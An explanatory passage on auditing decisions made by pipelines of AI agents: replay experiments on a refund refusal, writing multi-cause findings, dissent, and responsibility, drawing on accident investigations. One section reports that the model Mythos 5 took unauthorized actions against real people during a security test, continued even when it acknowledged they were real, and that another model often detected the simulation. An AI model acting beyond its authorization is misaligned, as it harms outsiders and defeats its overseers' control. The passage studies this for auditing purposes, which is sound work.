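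Before running a changed version, the auditor can ask someone who knows the pipeline to check that version for contradictions, including dates, totals and later messages that refer to the deleted text. Removing the complaint history also means removing every remark about it.

### A real incident in which the obvious explanation failed

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an investigation that used replay to test an explanation of a model's behavior. During one of the institute's security tests, the model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions against real people outside the test. It had written that these people were simulated, so the obvious explanation was that it acted because it mistook them for part of the test.

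In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from a summary of the model's earlier work. They changed one fact by adding up to 16 statements indicating that the people were real and had nothing to do with the test. Another program simulated all tool replies, so the replays could not harm anyone. With more statements, the model more often said, when asked directly, that its actions would harm a real person. But it continued those actions in every run, even with all 16 statements.

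If the mistaken belief had caused the behavior, correcting it should have made the behavior rarer. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction to stop, the model continued in only three of 25 runs, which suggests that the replays could have detected such a drop.

The test has weaknesses that an auditor should expect in similar tests. The researchers restored a summary instead of the full history, and Mythos 5 may still have suspected a simulation whatever the summary contained. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy. An auditor can check for this problem by searching the agents' reasoning in the placebo runs for remarks about being in a test. The incident also involved one model working alone, so it shows that replay can overturn a plausible explanation but not how well replay works when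 several agents share the job.

### What replay costs

The refund test takes little computing. Running five versions 50 times each makes 250 runs, and only the three checkers have to work again, so the test needs 750 short calls to a model. Testing long runs takes far more. The *ReplayRCA* study, including its pilots, took 6,258 continuations and processed nearly a billion tokens (word fragments). Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents, and they estimate that continuing the runs with a leading model would have needed ten to a hundred times as much computing.

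Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A fall from 88% to 18% is clear after 20 runs of each version, but an auditor would need about 220 of each to reliably detect a fall from 88% to 78%. A sensible plan is to start with 20 runs of each version, decide in advance when to continue, and pursue small effects only where they matter, for example if the suspected influence is a customer's nationality.

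If a script made the decision, the auditor can recompute it without a replay. Replay is worth doing when a language model read the disputed information and the explanation depends on how the model responded to it.

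## Write the finding when no single agent decided

The replays showed that two checkers' mistakes and a counting rule led to the refund refusal. The audit report has to state this so that a manager can act on it and a customer can dispute it. Accident investigators often face the same task, and pipeline auditors can borrow from how they write.

### How accident investigators report several causes

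On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, did not attribute the collision to just one cause, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Homendy (2026), the board's chair, presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

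The analysis begins with 15 findings about factors that did not contribute, such as fatigue, weather and mechanical faults. One of them rules out a staff shortage, which many readers would have assumed was the reason one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. The control tower was below its target staffing, but the board found that enough staff were present for the supervisor to have separated the two jobs. The contributing factors come next, starting with finding 16, that combining the jobs increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic.

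The board also compared what one party sent with what the other received. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's recorder showed that the crew never heard "pass behind that", because someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. An investigator with only the controller's side of the exchange would have concluded that the crew ignored an instruction. In a pipeline, the equivalent is to compare one agent's output with the next agent's input.

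A finding with several causes can still name who was responsible for them, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did for the midair collision over the Potomac River. The part of the probable cause quoted by the television station KEYT cites the Federal Aviation Administration for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review its routes regularly, and failing to act on recommendations. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also cites the US Army. If the investigation had stopped at the last people who could have prevented the collision, it would have blamed only the controller or the helicopter crew.

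### What the finding should contain

A finding about a pipeline can usually fit on one page. It needs seven parts:

1. *The outcome*, described narrowly. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that investigators may be unable to tie any individual to the environmental harm from an oil spill, but may well find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. "Poor treatment of a customer" is too broad in the same way, while "the refusal of this refund" is something a replay can test.

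2. *The rule that combined the agents' outputs*. The auditor should explain what it counted, what it left out, and what the same outputs would have produced under the obvious alternative.

3. *Each contributing act, with its measured effect and uncertainty*. Raw counts are best, for the acts changed separately and together. If nobody measured an effect, the finding should say so.

4. *Explanations tested and rejected*, with the results. Otherwise somebody will propose them again next month.

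5. *Dissent*, both among the agents and among the auditors.

6. *What the record cannot show*, such as inputs that nobody stored or choices that nobody documented.

7. *The standard of conduct*, meaning the rule by which the auditor calls an act a mistake, and who set it. This belongs in a separate part from the causes.

### The refund finding

The summarizing agent had given the customer one sentence:

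> We refused your refund because your parcel arrived on time.

Suppose that the marketplace's published terms state its refund rule, and that no document records who chose the counting rule. The auditor could write:

> The pipeline refused a refund that the marketplace owed the customer under its published terms, which promise one when a parcel is late and the seller is at fault. Two of three checking agents recommended refusal, and a script followed the majority. Checker 2 wrongly cleared the seller, and checker 3 wrongly found the parcel on time. Checker 1 answered both questions correctly and recommended a refund. Taking the majority answer to each question, instead of the majority recommendation, would have produced a refund. In 50 unchanged replays, the pipeline refused 44 times. Correcting checker 2 left 10 refusals, correcting checker 3 left 9, and correcting both left 2. The margin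 of error is 10 to 15 percentage points, so neither mistake clearly mattered more. Removing the customer's complaint history left 43 refusals, so the history was not the main cause. The record does not show why the checkers erred or who chose the counting rule.

The agent's sentence is partly right, because checker 3's mistake was a real cause. But the sentence attributes to the marketplace a view that the other two checkers rejected, and it leaves out the second mistake and the count.

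A manager who relied on the shorter finding would repair only whatever misled checker 3. That would help with similar requests, but checker 2 would still wrongly clear sellers, and the script would still turn unrelated objections into refusals. The longer finding points to all three repairs and includes replays that anyone who doubts it can repeat.

The finding is about fifteen times as long as the sentence, and the customer doesn't need most of it. A new letter could read: "Your parcel was late and the seller was at fault, so we owe you a refund. Two of our three checks made different mistakes, and our system followed the majority."

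### Keep the dissent

Checker 1 was right but was outvoted, so a finding that described only the majority would have omitted the one correct recommendation. Human investigators can also lose dissent unless they protect it, as courts do by publishing dissenting opinions with the ruling. In the DACA case, for example, readers can compare Justice Kavanaugh's argument with the majority's.

Members of an inquiry may have to fight for that space. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he recorded that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers' figure.

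Feynman also checked whether NASA had relaxed its standards elsewhere, as it had for the booster seals. He found that it had done so for the main engines. Turbine blades had cracked, and under one argument for continuing to fly, only a complete fracture counted as a failure. But he found no such decline in the flight software checks, which he rated as of the highest quality. An auditor who finds a bad counting rule in one pipeline should likewise examine the company's other pipelines and report which ones are sound.

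In a later lecture, Feynman (1987) described how his appendix was nearly left out. The commission's executive officer told him that everybody had seen it, but the other commissioners had not. The officer then crossed out whole sections. The chairman also added a recommendation that the commission had never discussed, and told Feynman that the others had outvoted him, although they had held no meeting. Feynman sent the chairman a telegram asking him to remove Feynman's signature unless he dropped the recommendation and ran the appendix unchanged. They compromised on the recommendation, and the appendix went in. This is one participant's account, but it shows how much publishing a dissent can depend on the people it criticizes.

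Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three of the ten members of the US inquiry into the 2007–2009 financial crisis, made a similar complaint in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They wrote that six of their colleagues had limited the length of the dissent, so it mentioned several topics only briefly.

A company should therefore decide before an audit starts that any auditor may attach a signed dissent that the lead author can't edit. The dissenting auditor should state which part of the finding they reject and what test could settle the disagreement. For example, an auditor who thinks a corrected finding in the replays also gave checker 2 a hint can propose a replay with the hint removed.

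### Many hands and the nearest human

We can know what caused the refusal without knowing who should be held responsible for it. In 1980, the political theorist Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to what an organization does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Holding only the organization responsible doesn't solve the problem, because it either blames all the members equally or excuses them all.

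Thompson instead applies two ordinary criteria to each person. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. The marketplace's developers could not have foreseen this particular refusal, but they could have foreseen that checkers would sometimes object on different grounds. For Thompson, it is enough that a competent official should have known such mistakes were likely.

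These criteria were made for people, but the checkers are software. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. An auditor can apply this by asking who wrote checker 3's instructions, who tested the script and who approved the release. These may be different people. Braham and van Hees call responsibility *fragmented* when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, as when one team is responsible for the lateness check and another for the count.

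Auditors may be tempted to skip this work and blame whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the result, in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

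Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's cases are a few famous accidents, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

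### The responsibility vacuum

Suppose the marketplace now requires a support employee to approve every refusal. The employee looks like a safeguard, but could easily become a crumple zone. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe the conditions under which this kind of approval means little. They write about software changes that AI agents produce and people approve, and define four terms:

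- *Authority* is the formal right to trigger a decision that is irreversible or binding, whether or not the person understands it.
- *Capacity* is the ability to reconstruct the decision in the time available, including its inputs, its steps and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it.
- A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it.
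- *Ritual review* is approval or rejection that no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding.

If a proper check of one refusal takes six minutes, the employee can check 80 in an eight-hour day. If the pipeline produces 600 in that time, the employee has 48 seconds for each. The employee has the authority to decide refunds but not the time to check them properly, while an engineer who could reconstruct a run has no authority over refunds. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past some ratio of decisions to reviewer capacity, review stops working as a check. They add that more automated tests make this worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the passing tests instead of the evidence.

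Romanchuk and Bondar write that the vacuum follows from their model's assumptions and needs no empirical validation. They observed no reviewers, and they leave the critical ratio unspecified. They also assume that review collapses suddenly, but a hurried employee might still catch the most obvious errors. An auditor can measure what the model leaves open by checking how long approvals took, whether the employee opened the trace, and how many deliberately planted errors the employee caught. These checks require a log that stores more than the word "approved."

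Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. A company can slow the pipeline to a rate people can check, make somebody responsible for batches of decisions or the whole system, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organization. The refund case supports making somebody responsible for the whole system, because one person can understand a counting rule but not 600 refusals a day.

### Give the counting rule an owner

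Thompson's remedy is similar. He proposes *design responsibility*, under which named people are assigned to monitor an organization's structure and change it, or recommend changes, when it is likely to cause harm. If they neglect that job, everyone knows who is answerable, even when many others contributed to the harm. They need to be independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. The developer who wrote the counting script knows it best but has a reason to defend it. Someone outside the developer's team who can read the code and the logs would be a better choice for the role.

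The marketplace controls the rule. Reid and colleagues call its situation *singular governance*, in which one organization governs every agent and can change the whole system. If the seller's or courier's agents also took part, the owner would need agreements with those companies.

The owner's duties can include writing down why the company chose this rule and working out, before launch, when it gives a different result from the alternative. Of the 64 possible sets of judgments, counting answers to each question grants a refund in 16, and counting recommendations grants one in 10. The rules disagree in six sets, all of which are the refund case with the checkers in some order. The owner can therefore have the software send every such case to a person.

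These duties apply from the day the company assigns them. It would be unfair to accuse somebody of neglecting duties created after the refusal. For the past case, the finding can only be that nobody had the job, and the marketplace still has to pay the refund.

### Objections to several causes

A finding with many causes need not let everyone off. Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because, if it worked for one person, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. When all three checkers wrongly refuse, each refusal counts as a cause under this test.

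The objection does hold for findings that leave out who acted. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared". Thompson complains that reformers could not find who had failed to share it, so they could not tell which job to redesign. A simple precaution is to name who or what performed each contributing act in the finding.

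Part of the objection remains, since Thompson concedes that an organization can do more harm than its members are individually responsible for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider claims of such shortfalls "too quick" and attribute them mainly to method. In a pipeline, sometimes nobody did anything wrong. Each agent in the rejected purchase added a reasonable safety margin, and if nobody had a duty to check the total, an honest finding will assign no blame.

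Another complaint is that readers need one story to learn from. Hennessey and colleagues rejected single-cause explanations of the financial crisis as simplistic, but they also criticized their own commission's majority for listing nearly everything that had gone wrong: "When everything is important, nothing is." They tested proposed causes against other countries. Britain, Spain and Australia also had housing bubbles, despite very different mortgage systems, so American mortgage practices could not be the whole explanation. The dissenters identified ten causes as essential, though Thompson notes that these were mostly impersonal forces.

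An auditor can leave out more than that, because replay shows which changes affect the outcome. The finding can then open with a single, true story: "Two checks made different mistakes, and a counting rule turned them into a refusal." The complaint is stronger when an outcome has many unrelated causes, as the financial crisis did. Any version short enough to remember will then omit some of them, and the auditor should label it as partial.

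The people affected raise a different concern, that they are owed a reason they can contest. A customer can dispute "your parcel arrived on time" with a delivery receipt, but cannot use replay percentages to contest a refusal. The solution is to give the customer both grounds and explain what would change the result. In the refund case, disproving either ground would have changed one recommendation and won the refund, so the first letter should have included that information.

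That reply doesn't fully answer the concern. No wording can truthfully give the customer the marketplace's reason for refusing, because the pipeline never settled on one. If a company wants or is legally required to give such a reason, its pipeline has to decide each question before it decides the case.
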